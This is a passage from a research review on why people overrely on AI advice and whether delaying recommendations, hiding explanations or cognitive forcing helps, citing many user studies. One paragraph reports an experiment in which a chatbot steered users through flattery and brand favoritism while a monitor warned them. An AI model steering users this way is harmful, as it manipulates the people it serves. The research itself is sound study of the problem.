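Research on irrelevant detail is more encouraging for Ehsan and Riedl, though it doesn't support friction. Seductive details are interesting but irrelevant additions to a lesson, such as jokes, cat videos and background music. Washington State University's *Seductive details inhibit learning* (2020) describes a meta-analysis of 58 studies with more than 7,500 students, in which students who received such details learned less. A later meta-analysis of 177 effects, *Seductive Details, Cognitive Load, and Academic Achievements*, found a small harm (*g* = −0.16). Hiding distractions therefore probably helps a little, but by making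 the material easier. Ehsan and Riedl propose combining this with friction, which is meant to make the user's work harder.

### Checking when it is worth the effort

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue that overreliance is partly a strategic choice, in which people weigh, perhaps unconsciously, the benefit of checking the AI against the effort it would take. That would explain why people rarely use an automatically suggested reply for an important email to their boss.

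A simplified version assumes that checking always leads to the right answer. If the AI is wrong with probability *p*, a right answer is worth *b*, and checking costs *c* in effort, then checking pays when

*p* × *b* > *c*

If an AI is wrong 20% of the time and a right answer is worth 50 cents, checking the AI's answer is worth up to 10 cents of effort. If a right answer is worth only one cent, checking is worth at most a fifth of a cent, and most people would not bother.

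Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 online workers, who had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI recommended an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people working alone had scored in pilot tests. Some participants also saw the AI's route, which passed through a wall whenever the recommendation was wrong. Participants practiced with feedback and then did the main set of mazes without it.

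Study 1, with 340 people, compared a highlighted route with the recommendation alone. The route made no clear difference to overreliance on small mazes (10 by 10 squares) or medium ones (25 by 25), although the researchers had expected it to help on the medium ones. On large mazes (50 by 50), it reduced overreliance, and accuracy rose. In Study 2, another 170 people received the route as written directions, such as "left, left, up, right, down", which they had to trace through the maze. They overrelied more than people with the highlighted route, and about as much as people with no explanation.

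In Study 3, one explanation highlighted the AI's route but stopped if the route crossed a wall. On large mazes, people who saw this incomplete route overrelied less than those given only the recommendation or written directions, but not clearly less than those who saw the whole route. In another version, the route turned blue after the wall, and overreliance fell to zero. Only 16 people saw the incomplete route and 15 the blue one, and Vasconcelos and colleagues describe the study as exploratory. Still, the study illustrates how leaving something out can make checking easier, since a line that ends at a wall draws attention to the wall.

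The other two studies looked at benefits. The 114 people in Study 4 solved large mazes for a bonus of one cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They overrelied on the AI less when the bonus was higher. Study 5 measured how much people valued explanations. Its 76 participants chose repeatedly between 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's recommendation and a smaller sum for solving it with both the recommendation and an explanation. The smaller sum rose or fell after each choice, to find the point where the two options seemed equally good. People gave up an estimated 17 credits more for a highlighted route on medium mazes than on small ones, and 19 more for a highlighted route than for written directions.

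The bonus result is the best evidence that people adjust their effort, because only the reward changed. The results for the different routes are harder to interpret, because a blue line beyond a wall is easy to see and people may have caught the error without weighing effort against reward. Vasconcelos and colleagues measured overreliance but not underreliance, so most of the studies don't show whether people also rejected more good recommendations.

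Mazes are also an unusually favorable case because anyone can check a route by following it. Vasconcelos acknowledged in Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) that developers have few techniques for producing explanations that take much less work to check than the task takes to do.

The cost-benefit account can also explain almost any result unless researchers measure in advance how much effort each task and explanation takes. Vasconcelos and colleagues plausibly suggest that cognitive forcing works by making it harder to rely on the AI, and that explanations failed in an earlier experiment because one task was too easy and the explanations for another were too complicated.

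### Alternatives that never come to mind

Someone who examines a bad recommendation carefully may still accept it if no other answer comes to mind. Pham, Illingworth-Vera and Thomas (2026) argue in *AI interventions as hypothesis cues* that some overreliance arises this way. They describe an AI's output as a cue that brings one hypothesis to mind before competing ones.

Suppose an AI suggests to a doctor that a patient with a cough and chest pain has pneumonia, and lists the signs that fit. The suggestion makes the doctor think of pneumonia, and the list strengthens the idea. The doctor looks for more signs of pneumonia, finds some and can explain the diagnosis carefully, but never considers a blood clot in the lung. To an observer, this would look like blind acceptance, even though the doctor thought quite hard.

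People can keep only a few possibilities in mind at once, especially under time pressure, and the first ones they think of influence which evidence they look for. Pham and colleagues therefore expect the timing and content of an explanation to matter. Reasons that support the recommendation should narrow a person's thinking most if the person sees them before forming a view. An explanation that includes an alternative answer, and the evidence needed to choose between the two, should broaden the person's thinking. A confidence percentage may help less, because it doesn't show the doctor what else to consider.

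Pham and colleagues draw on earlier research on memory and diagnosis and report no experiment of their own. If they are right, two people who trust an AI equally and try equally hard could still rely on it differently, because one of them thought of more alternatives. Researchers could test this by asking participants which possibilities they considered. Many standard tasks would be a poor test because they list the options on the screen, as the maze studies did with their four exits.

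### Whether people notice what is missing

A partial explanation can prompt thought only if readers notice the gap. In *How people detect incomplete explanations*, Korman and Khemlani found that people judge completeness partly by whether the causes are connected. They asked 51 people to rate explanations of imaginary things, such as a factory device, from 1 (definitely incomplete) to 5 (definitely complete). A chain in which A causes B and B causes C averaged 3.56. Two separate causes of C, also given in two statements, averaged 3.02. A single statement that A causes C averaged 2.71.

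People can notice when an explanation is missing a middle step, at least when asked to judge whether it is complete. It may be harder to notice that an explanation leaves out all the evidence against its conclusion, because the remaining steps can still connect.

Technical language can also hide gaps in an explanation. *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (Cruz and Lombrozo, 2025) reports nine experiments with 6,698 people. Many of the experiments used circular explanations, which only restate the fact in question. One was meant to explain why some candy sparks when crushed: "Because candy is crushed, this can result in visible light". Readers could tell that such explanations had gaps. When the researchers added phrases like "charged leptons collide", readers found the explanations more satisfying and saw fewer gaps, but did not find them easier to understand.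 Invented words such as "dryholysis" had the same effect, so readers can't have been learning from the jargon. They seem to have assumed that it filled the gap.

Something similar may have happened to the people who took the robot's unlabelled numbers as a sign of intelligence. If a designer shortens an explanation but keeps its technical terms, users could be satisfied without doing any extra thinking.

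People became more critical when they tried to explain the phenomenon themselves. In one experiment, 512 people rated circular explanations, wrote their own and then rated the originals again. They became less satisfied with the jargon-filled versions and saw more gaps in them, but saw about as many gaps in the plain versions as before. Trying to answer a follow-up question had a similar effect in another experiment. Cruz and Lombrozo measured opinions of explanations, so it is unclear whether the same exercise would help people reject bad recommendations. The exercise seems a more promising form of friction than an ugly font, because people put the effort into the content they have to judge.

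### What each account predicts

Pham and colleagues make some of the predictions in the last column themselves. Most of the others are inferences from the accounts.

| What the designer hides | Inattention | Cost-benefit | Hypothesis cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer, until the user has tried | Less overreliance | Less overreliance, unless a quick guess is enough to reveal the answer | Less overreliance, if the user can think of alternatives |
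| The means of checking | Less overreliance, if the user notices the gap | More overreliance | Depends on which answer the hidden material supports |
| Irrelevant detail | Little change | Slightly less overreliance, if the detail slowed checking | Little change, unless the detail favored one answer |

Hiding the answer should help on all three accounts, but for different reasons. If the problem is inattention, people have to start thinking because there is no answer to accept. If the problem is effort, people may still avoid thinking. Someone facing a large maze for little pay can enter a random guess to reveal the AI's answer and then accept it. The benefit should therefore shrink as tasks get harder or rewards get smaller. If the problem is a lack of alternatives, spending a minute listing possible diagnoses could help, but a random guess would not, however long it took.

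The accounts' predictions differ most when an explanation leaves out information the user needs to check the AI's answer. Suppose the designer erases part of the AI's route. The gap might prompt an inattentive user to trace the missing part and discover a wall. A user who is saving effort would find checking harder, and would be more likely to accept exit B or ignore the AI altogether. Study 1 supports the second prediction, because on large mazes people without the route overrelied more than people with it. But that study removed the whole route, so experiments with partial explanations are a closer test.

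Under the hypothesis-cue account, by contrast, hiding the list of signs that fit pneumonia might help the doctor, because the list makes one diagnosis more prominent. But hiding a comparison between pneumonia and a blood clot would do harm, even if the comparison were long and tiring to read.

Removing irrelevant detail could make checking a little easier, but it gives an inattentive user no new reason to stop and think. Seductive details have only a small effect on learning, so any gain would probably be modest. A designer may also mistake something useful, such as the lending system's outdated loan limit, for clutter.

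## Does holding back the AI's recommendation improve decisions?

All three explanations of why people follow bad advice support hiding the AI's answer until people have tried the task themselves. Designers can delay the recommendation or leave it out, and researchers have tested both. The idea behind delaying it comes from medicine and is older than these AI systems.

### Cognitive forcing before AI

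Doctors who make a wrong diagnosis often know enough to make the right one, but they settle on an idea too early or put the facts together badly. In 2003 the emergency physician Pat Croskerry published a paper on "cognitive forcing strategies" against such errors. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) adapted the approach to AI in *To Trust or to Think*. They distinguish cognitive forcing, which interrupts the decision at hand, from courses and simulations about bias, which are supposed to improve doctors' later decisions. Cognitive forcing might require a doctor to complete a checklist, take a "diagnostic time-out" or explicitly rule out an alternative. For example, the doctor might have to explain why a patient's cough and chest pain are not caused by a blood clot before recording pneumonia.

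Controlled trials in medicine gave mixed results. Buçinca and colleagues cite research in which cognitive forcing improved diagnoses more than teaching did. O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, ran a randomized trial in which volunteers from the UK, Ireland and North America diagnosed written cases that tend to bias people's reasoning. The forcing tool did not reduce their errors.

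In medicine, cognitive forcing made doctors question their own ideas. When an AI supplies the idea, a designer can also decide when the person sees it.

### Three ways to delay the answer

Buçinca and colleagues showed people photos of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in each meal with a low-carbohydrate one that had a similar flavor. Participants chose both ingredients from lists of about ten. A simulated AI suggested replacements and estimated how much carbohydrate each would cut and how similar it would taste. For a quarter of the meals, the AI missed the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing a different ingredient.

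Three designs delayed the suggestion:

- *On demand*: participants saw it only if they clicked a button.
- *Update*: participants made their own choice first, then saw the suggestion and could change their minds.
- *Wait*: participants saw a message that the AI was processing the image for 30 seconds before the suggestion appeared.

Two ordinary designs showed the AI's suggestion and its explanation at once, and one also showed the AI's confidence when the AI was unsure. In another condition, people worked without AI. The analysis covered 199 online workers, who each tried two designs.

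| Share who found the main source of carbohydrates | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Suggestion delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals on which the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, participants who saw its suggestion immediately followit 64% of the time, compared with 48% for those who saw it later. Delaying the suggestion reduced overreliance, but people without AI still did much better on the same meals. The delays made up for less than half of the drop in performance caused by the bad advice.

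Overall accuracy rose by only one point. A gain of 19 points on a quarter of the meals should have raised it by almost five, so participants must have lost most of that gain on the other meals. The averages imply that when the AI was right, participants found the main source of carbohydrates about 72% of the time with an immediate suggestion and 67% with a delayed one. Forcing seems to have reduced overreliance and increased underreliance, much like the devil's advocate in *Beyond Recommender*. With either kind of design, people did worse than the AI alone, which was right 75% of the time.

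Buçinca and colleagues also describe a trade-off: the designs that reduced overreliance most got the worst ratings. Their evidence is correlational. People who did well on the meals where the AI's suggestion was wrong tended to trust the system less and be less keen to use it. But they rated the system after finishing the meal tasks, so some of them may have trusted it less because they had caught its mistakes.

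The average ratings show little dislike of the delays. On five-point scales, trust averaged 3.72 with the delays and 3.91 without them, and willingness to use the system averaged 3.62 with them and 3.78 without. Both differences could be due to chance. Participants found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 against 2.64), but they didn't find the task harder. The three forcing designs didn't differ clearly in performance or ratings, so the experiment can't show which kind of delay works best.

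Buçinca and colleagues then split participants at the median score for need for cognition, the trait of enjoying effortful thought. They concluded that forcing mostly helped the high scorers. A fully correct answer had both the right ingredient and the best replacement. When the AI's suggestion for a meal was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among high scorers. Among low scorers it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance.

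The gap is smaller for the first step alone. Finding the main source of carbohydrates improved from 8% to 29% among high scorers and from 9% to 26% among low scorers. High scorers also had more overreliance to reduce. When suggestions appeared immediately, they followed 77% of the wrong ones, while low scorers followed 50% and made more mistakes of their own instead. This is the opposite of what one would expect if low scorers were the most likely to overrely on AI.

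High scorers, the people who enjoy thinking, were also the ones who objected to the delays. Their trust fell from 3.89 to 3.56 and their willingness to use the system fell from 3.75 to 3.44, while low scorers' ratings did not clearly change.

### Reasons without an answer

When the AI's answer is only delayed, users can still accept it without reading the explanation. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, compared what people learned from an answer with an explanation and from an explanation alone. They reasoned that people learn from an explanation only if they think about it, so they used learning as a sign that people had done so.

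Participants decided which of two meals contained more of a nutrient like fat or fiber. Each question depended on one fact, such as that avocados are a significant source of fat. Each fact came up in three questions. The first tested what participants already knew, the second came with help from an AI, and the third tested whether they had learned anything. For comparison, other questions came without AI help, and participants learned afterward whether they had answered correctly, sometimes with a short explanation.

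Gajos and Mamykina tested one design per experiment:

| What the AI provided | Participants | Better decisions with help? | Learning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation at once | 251 | Yes | No |
| Recommendation and explanation after the person's own answer | 268 | Yes | No |
| Explanation only | 221, then 300 in a repeat | Yes | Yes |

Answering first did not lead to learning, which surprised the researchers. They think people given a recommendation can act on it and ignore the reason, whereas people given only the reason must use it to work out an answer. In a similar finding they cite, people who saw their position on a map found their way equally well with or without arrows telling them where to turn, but learned more about the route without the arrows.

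The experiments don't show whether explanations alone reduce overreliance. Participants were told that the AI sometimes made mistakes, but it was always right, so they had none to catch. A false explanation could mislead someone who reasons from it carefully. Each design also had its own experiment, so participants weren't randomly assigned between answering first and seeing only an explanation.

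The explanations were also unusually easy to use. Someone who reads that avocados are a significant source of fat, and sees an avocado in one of the two meals, can infer the answer with little effort. Gajos and Mamykina's approach of withholding the answer but providing such an explanation should therefore work well if people weigh effort against reward. A long or technical explanation might not have the same effect. People may also differ in how much they gain, since earlier research cited in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* found that people high in need for cognition benefit more from explanations alone.

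*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* reports an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to call for medical help or the police in mental health crises. Without AI, their decisions showed no bias. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups called the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. Their decisions stayed unbiased when the biased AI only attached a descriptive flag to the case, without recommending an action.

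This is stronger evidence that leaving out a recommendation can protect people from a bad one. The effect when the AI is right is less clear. If participants kept their original decisions because the flags hardly influenced them, they might ignore flags from an accurate AI just as easily.

### Evaluative AI

Miller (2023) argues in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* that many decision-support systems should stop giving recommendations. He describes two imaginary friends with excellent judgment. Bluster always tells you which decision is right, even when unsure, and then justifies it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against it. Prudence does the same for any other option you suggest, but never tells you what to choose. Miller thinks current AI systems behave like Bluster and should behave more like Prudence.

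He calls the alternative evaluative AI. The system helps a person narrow down the options and presents evidence for and against each one, including options it rates as unlikely. A doctor who suspects pneumonia could ask what evidence supports and contradicts that diagnosis, then ask the same about a blood clot. A contrastive explanation, which explains why the AI chose pneumonia rather than a blood clot, gives only the evidence that favors the AI's choice. If the doctor disagrees, it does little to help them argue for a blood clot.

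Miller bases the proposal on abductive reasoning, the process of finding the best explanation for something puzzling. A person notices the puzzle, thinks of possible causes, looks for evidence for and against them, and tentatively settles on one. For a doctor, the puzzle is the patient's symptoms. When an AI announces a diagnosis and explains it, its answer becomes a second puzzle, because the doctor also has to work out why the AI gave it. The doctor may then spend time evaluating the AI's reasoning instead of the patient's condition.

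Miller's argument differs from the usual case for friction. He warns against designs that try to suppress fast thinking, because experts often use intuition to find the options worth considering. He cites a study of gastroenterology diagnoses in which intuition did better than deliberately testing hypotheses. He wants the system to support both kinds of thinking, mainly for important, infrequent decisions when an accountable person has time to explore. The system would be a poor fit for someone who sorts hundreds of routine loan applications a day.

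When Miller described the two friends during a talk, more than 100 people preferred Prudence and three preferred Bluster. This vote doesn't show which system people would use when they are busy. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, acknowledges that evaluative AI takes more effort and that decision makers may prefer a simple recommendation.

To present evidence on both sides, a system has to calculate what each fact supports. One method is called weight of evidence:

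weight of evidence = log (probability of the fact if the hypothesis is true ÷ probability of the fact if it is false)

Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of melanomas have an irregular border but only 20% of other skin spots do. An irregular border then triples the odds of melanoma, so its weight is log 3, or about 1.1. A feature less common in melanomas than in other spots gets a negative weight and counts as evidence against melanoma. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a tool of this kind, which shows users the positive and negative evidence for several skin cancer diagnoses.

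In *Towards the New XAI* (2024), Le, Miller and colleagues tested the method with human participants. Those who received evidence for and against the options decided more accurately, and relied less on the AI, than those who received a recommendation. They also did better than people who received only an explanation. Underreliance was slightly higher than with a recommendation, but accuracy still rose, so participants must have avoided more errors than they made by missing good advice.

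People who saw explanations alone were less accurate than those who saw evidence covering both sides. Since neither group was given the answer, the difference suggests that people also benefited from seeing both sides, as the hypothesis-cue account predicts.

In a related experiment, *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) measured how people use evidence they can inspect themselves. The study gave 208 online workers eight claims to check. For each claim, an AI gave a verdict of true or false and its level of certainty, and participants could click to open two documents it had used. The AI was wrong half the time. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third got no explanation. Participants then chose to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

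Participants followed 73% of the AI's correct verdicts and 36% of its wrong ones, with no clear difference between the groups. They said they had relied on the documents in 68% of their decisions, more than on anything else. Leaving out the explanation led more people to open all the documents (83%, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups with explanations), but it didn't clearly improve their decisions.

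The experiment does not test evaluative AI or the value of having evidence versus having none, because everyone saw a verdict and could open the documents. It does suggest that easy access to evidence matters. Warren and colleagues note that people in earlier studies followed only 10% to 28% of links to outside sources, perhaps because those sources took more effort to check.

In a pilot version of their task, Warren and colleagues asked a few people to judge whether each claim was true, without a time limit. Even with no extra friction, these people often concentrated on the documents and ignored the AI, which is closer to what Miller wants. To get people to engage with the AI, the researchers changed the question to whether its verdict was good enough to use and set a five-minute limit.

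### When answering first did not help

The most direct challenge to cognitive forcing comes from *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl et al., 2026), which tested whether doctors would notice that an AI was malfunctioning. The 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 resident physicians and 11 more experienced doctors. Each listened to 40 recordings of heart sounds and classified them as normal or abnormal.

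Half of the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they heard the recording. The other half classified the recording first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. All participants had learned at the start that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. Its actual accuracy was 90% in the first ten recordings, 60% and 50% in the next two sets, and 0% in the last set.

Average accuracy fell along with it, from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Answering first made no overall difference. But in the last block, those who answered first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. Every recommendation in that block was wrong and there were only two options, so every mistake was overreliance. The overreliance rates were therefore 48% for those who answered first and 35% for those who saw the recommendation first.

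The 12.5-point gap is only weak evidence that answering first did harm. Each group had only 24 people, and individuals differed greatly, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about −2 to 27 points. However, the pattern across the four blocks differed between the groups, and in the last block the difference was in the opposite direction to the one Schlicker and colleagues had predicted.

Participants heard each recording while looking at pictures of its sound waves, but in the last block the researchers deliberately paired the sound of one recording with the pictures of another as an extra sign that the system was failing. It is therefore unclear whether the AI's errors or the mismatch produced the results in that block.

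The mismatch probably doesn't explain everything. People who answered before seeing the AI's recommendation were given the same mismatched recordings, and their initial answers were not clearly less accurate than in earlier blocks. Their accuracy fell after they saw the recommendation, which was always wrong in this block, so anyone who switched to it gave up a correct answer.

Participants' confidence in their own initial answers also fell, although the accuracy of those answers stayed about the same. Their trust in the AI declined more slowly. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that people who kept disagreeing with a supposedly excellent system began to doubt themselves rather than the system. Only six of the 48 mentioned afterward that the AI had become less reliable, and even when asked directly, only 18 said they had noticed a change in the system.

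Forcing also failed in a study of psychiatric emergencies by Vejandla and colleagues (*Scientific Reports*, 2026). The study tested three forcing designs with 373 participants, who judged the risk of violence with help from a biased AI. According to *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), none of the three reduced the influence of the AI's bias, particularly on people low in need for cognition. This fits Buçinca and colleagues' concern that forcing may do least for people least inclined to think hard.

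### Forcing and written answers

With generated text, people can do more than accept or reject a recommendation. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025) studied 34 employees of a large company who wrote replies to questions about vacation, health insurance and other benefits. The replies were meant to train a chatbot. For each of eight questions, participants had a company document and an AI-suggested reply. Four of the suggestions sounded plausible but had no basis in the document.

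Each participant used one of three forcing designs on half of the questions and worked without it on the rest. *Formulate* required them to write a reply before seeing the AI's. *Read First* showed them the document before the rest of the task. *Highlight* colored the parts of the document that resembled the AI's reply. Highlighting is arguably not forcing, since it made checking easier and didn't require participants to do anything before continuing.

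The researchers scored each reply on six yes-or-no questions about its accuracy, completeness and faithfulness to the document. Replies averaged 5.77 when the AI's suggestion was sound and 4.34 when it was not. None of the three designs clearly reduced this drop or changed how often people used the unsound suggestions.

Some participants wrote a correct reply before seeing the AI's, then added the AI's wrong answer to it. In a task about booking hotels for personal travel, one participant told the employee in the final reply that a corporate credit card was fine and then said to use a personal one. People writing text can keep both answers without resolving the disagreement, which they can't do when choosing between "normal" and "abnormal". Answering first may encourage this by giving people a reply of their own to combine with the AI's.

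One participant who used Formulate complained that it was "always easier to edit someone's work than to start from scratch". People who used Highlight objected that it often colored the wrong passage, but a participant who used Read First was glad of the time to pause and read.

### What separates the successes from the failures

Forcing can reduce overreliance only if there is enough of it to reduce and people can do better on their own. The meal experiment met both conditions. Unaided participants found the right ingredient on about half of the difficult meals, but those given an immediate suggestion found it on only 8%. In the study of written replies, forcing had few errors to prevent, because participants used just 13% of the unsound suggestions and 92% of the sound ones.

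The heart-sound experiment seems to have met both conditions too, so something else must explain why answering first failed. One possibility is what participants believed about the AI. Answering first shows a person that they disagree with it, but not which of them is right. If a person is right with probability *h*, the AI is right with probability *a*, and their errors are independent, then in a task with two options:

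chance that the AI is right when they disagree = *a*(1 − *h*) ÷ [*a*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *a*)]

A doctor who is right 80% of the time should usually defer to an AI that is 96% accurate, the figure Schlicker and colleagues gave their participants, because the AI will be right in 86% of their disagreements. If the AI's accuracy has fallen to 50%, it will be right in only 20% of disagreements, and the doctor should usually keep their own answer. The doctor can't work out which situation applies by thinking carefully about the heart sound. Frequent disagreement is a clue, but participants received no feedback on their answers, and most of them did not realize that the AI was getting worse.

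On this reading, many participants may have thought hard about the recording and then sensibly deferred to a system with an excellent reported record. An accurate warning that the system's performance had dropped might have helped them more than another step of reflection.

It may also matter whether people ever see the recommendation. Results were fairly encouraging in the studies that left it out, where people learned from explanations alone, resisted a biased AI that only flagged cases, and decided more accurately with evidence on both sides. Results were mixed for designs that only delayed it. The two studies of mental health emergencies hint at this difference, since descriptive flags kept an AI's bias from affecting decisions in one, but three forcing designs failed to do so in the other.

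But these studies used different tasks and participants, and the designs that left out the recommendation usually gave people other information in its place. A fairer test would give everyone the same evidence from an AI that is sometimes wrong. One group would never see a recommendation, a second would see it after answering, and a third would see it immediately. The results would have to include decisions on cases where the AI was right.

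Poonsiriwong and colleagues' own experiment separates the effects of information and effort more directly, though it concerns manipulation rather than ordinary mistakes. Their 150 participants planned a trip and prepared a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes steered them toward particular choices, such as by flattering them or favoring a brand. A separate program monitored the conversation and warned some participants when it detected this. Participants followed 72% of the steered recommendations without warnings and 54% with them. When they also had to write a response to each warning, they followed 63%, which was not clearly different from either figure.

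The warning seems to have helped by giving people new information, and requiring a response added no detectable benefit. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect in either direction.

Effort also affects whether people keep using a system. Riva, quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, suggests that professionals in medicine and law may tolerate friction, but that consumers usually abandon systems that demand it, even when it would improve their decisions. Participants in experiments can rarely abandon the system, whereas a shopper who has to wait 30 seconds for every hotel review label can stop using it.

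Buçinca and colleagues therefore suggest using forcing only in the few cases where it is likely to improve the final decision, and Ashktorab and colleagues suggest using it when the AI's confidence is low. Either approach would reduce the burden and limit how often people reject good advice. Both require the system to predict when it is likely to be wrong. If an AI malfunctioned but its confidence stayed high, as might have happened in the heart-sound experiment, it would not trigger forcing when doctors most needed it.

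## Does hiding part of an explanation improve decisions?

Designers can keep the recommendation on the screen but cut down the explanation beside it. Experiments on this have given conflicting results, and much depends on what the designers removed. Some hid or toned down distracting details, like the historical fact beside the maze, while others removed evidence that people needed to check the answer, like part of the route.

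### Part of a solution

De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test, in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*. They gave people an AI's suggestions with no explanation, a partial explanation or a full one. In one experiment, 264 participants looked for the shortest path through a graph, a network of points joined by lines of different lengths. In the other, 210 participants corrected a text. The full explanation was the AI's complete solution, while the partial one left out some of the path or corrections for people to work out themselves.

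Poonsiriwong and colleagues note that partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but that the complete solution reduced it further. Adding half of the solution to a system that offers no explanation could therefore reduce overreliance, but hiding half of a solution that is already shown in full would probably increase it. Selective concealment does the latter, so the result counts against it, at least when the hidden part is evidence.

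The paper's subtitle, "Reducing Overreliance on AI Systems Through Partial Explanations", makes this easy to miss. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (De Jong, 2026) includes the experiments among its evidence that strategies such as cognitive forcing reduce overreliance and improve decisions, but doesn't mention that full explanations did better.

An invented example shows how hiding part of an explanation might make decisions worse. Suppose there are two walking routes to a station. The park route has a 2-minute stretch followed by a 7-minute one, and the school route has a 4-minute stretch followed by a 3-minute one. An AI wrongly gives 9 minutes as the shortest time and shows the park route as its explanation. Someone who sees the whole route can see the slow stretch and has a reason to look for a way around it. If the designer hides that stretch,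 the person sees only the 2-minute walk to the park, which looks like a good start.

If the designer hides the first stretch instead, the remaining 7 minutes already equal the whole walk past the school, so anyone who compares the two can reject the AI's answer. Both explanations leave out half of the route, but only this one reveals the problem.

The incomplete route in Vasconcelos and colleagues' mazes worked like the second version, since the line stopped exactly where it hit a wall. The researchers could stop it there because they knew where the error was, but a real system that could locate its own error could correct its answer instead.

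The full route to the station lets people add up the minutes, but unlike a route through a maze, it doesn't fully verify the answer, because a quicker route might exist. Full explanations might therefore help less with shortest paths than with mazes, but they still beat partial ones.

Engagement also depended on difficulty. According to de Jong, participants engaged with the forcing design when they felt able to reason for themselves and otherwise relied on the AI's suggestions. This fits the cost-benefit account. It is also discouraging for designers who hope that a gap in the explanation will make people think, because the gap has least effect on the problems people find hardest, where they are also least likely to notice a mistake unaided.

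Like Buçinca and colleagues, de Jong and colleagues found that forcing helped people high in need for cognition the most. Other recent studies of this trait found different patterns. Cau (2025) found no significant difference in accuracy or mental effort between high and low scorers who judged loan applications with several styles of explanation. Cau and Spano (2025) found that low scorers benefited from local explanations, which cover a single prediction instead of the whole model. Neither study removed parts of an explanation, so they don't directly contradict de Jong and colleagues, but they make it risky to assume that low scorers need less explanation.

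Hiding part of an explanation could still be worthwhile if it helps people learn. De Jong suggests that withholding an AI's suggestions may help novices develop their own reasoning, while experts may find it tedious. De Jong also warns that people may get used to repeated prompts and answer them without thinking. Most experiments last a single session, which is too short to show whether people learn or start answering without thinking.

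### When detail hides an error

The case for hiding detail is stronger when the detail distracts people from the evidence. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports an early demonstration from four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated apartment prices in New York with help from a statistical model. Everyone saw the same facts about each apartment, such as its size and number of rooms, and the same predicted price. Some people also saw the model's formula, which added $350,000 for every bathroom and $1,000 for every square foot.

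The formula didn't account for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so it badly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the formula moved less far from the inflated price than those who didn't, although seeing it might have been expected to help them catch the mistake. The same happened in a second experiment, with 750 people and prices a tenth as high. For a less extreme apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, neither experiment found a clear difference between the groups in how far they moved from the model's price.

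The formula did help people understand the model. Those who saw a version with only two features were the best at predicting the model's output. But they didn't follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments, where doing so would have improved their estimates. People who saw a longer formula with eight features did worst in the first two experiments, though the researchers found this in an unplanned analysis.

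Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected information overload, with the numbers in the formula drawing attention away from the odd layout. The guessing task may also have contributed. Participants in those two experiments had to guess the model's prediction before giving their own estimate, and people who could see the formula made better guesses. Because the model's price was inflated, these better guesses were inflated too and could have pulled their own estimates upward.

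In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they encountered the model, and seeing the formula was no longer a disadvantage. Answering first may have given them a chance to notice the extra bathrooms. But they also had their first estimate in front of them when they made the final one, so this experiment couldn't separate the two explanations.

The fourth experiment, with 800 people, dropped the guessing step. It also added a warning for half of the participants, which appeared on two apartments with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The warning pointed out the unusual combination and asked people to take it into account. Each participant was in one of four groups:

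| | Formula visible | Formula hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **No warning** | Smallest corrections | Larger corrections |
| **Warning** | Larger corrections than without a warning | About the same as with the formula visible |

This experiment comes closest to testing Ehsan and Riedl's proposal, because it varied revealing and hiding separately. People who saw the warning but not the formula got something like a seamful explanation. The warning improved estimates overall. Hiding the formula clearly helped people who had no warning, but it added no detectable benefit for those who had one. For the more unusual of the two apartments, which had only 350 square feet, the results are still compatible with a small benefit from hiding the formula.

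If that pattern holds elsewhere, designers should look for the fact that exposes an error before they try to reduce clutter. But the warning appeared only where the model was badly wrong. A real system would sometimes raise false alarms, and participants already made their estimates worse when they departed from the model on ordinary apartments. The warning also combined a fact with an instruction, so the experiment doesn't show whether the fact alone would have been enough.

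The formula may distract from the user's task, but a developer would want to see it. The researchers found the model's weak spot by reading the formula, which showed that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms.

A recent experiment also suggests that showing more can make errors harder to correct. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared a single combined recommendation with advice split up by type of data, and people overrode wrong advice measurably less often when it was split. The experiment also tested written explanations. These reduced underreliance, raising acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, but had no clear effect on overreliance. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them.

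### Graying out words that seem irrelevant

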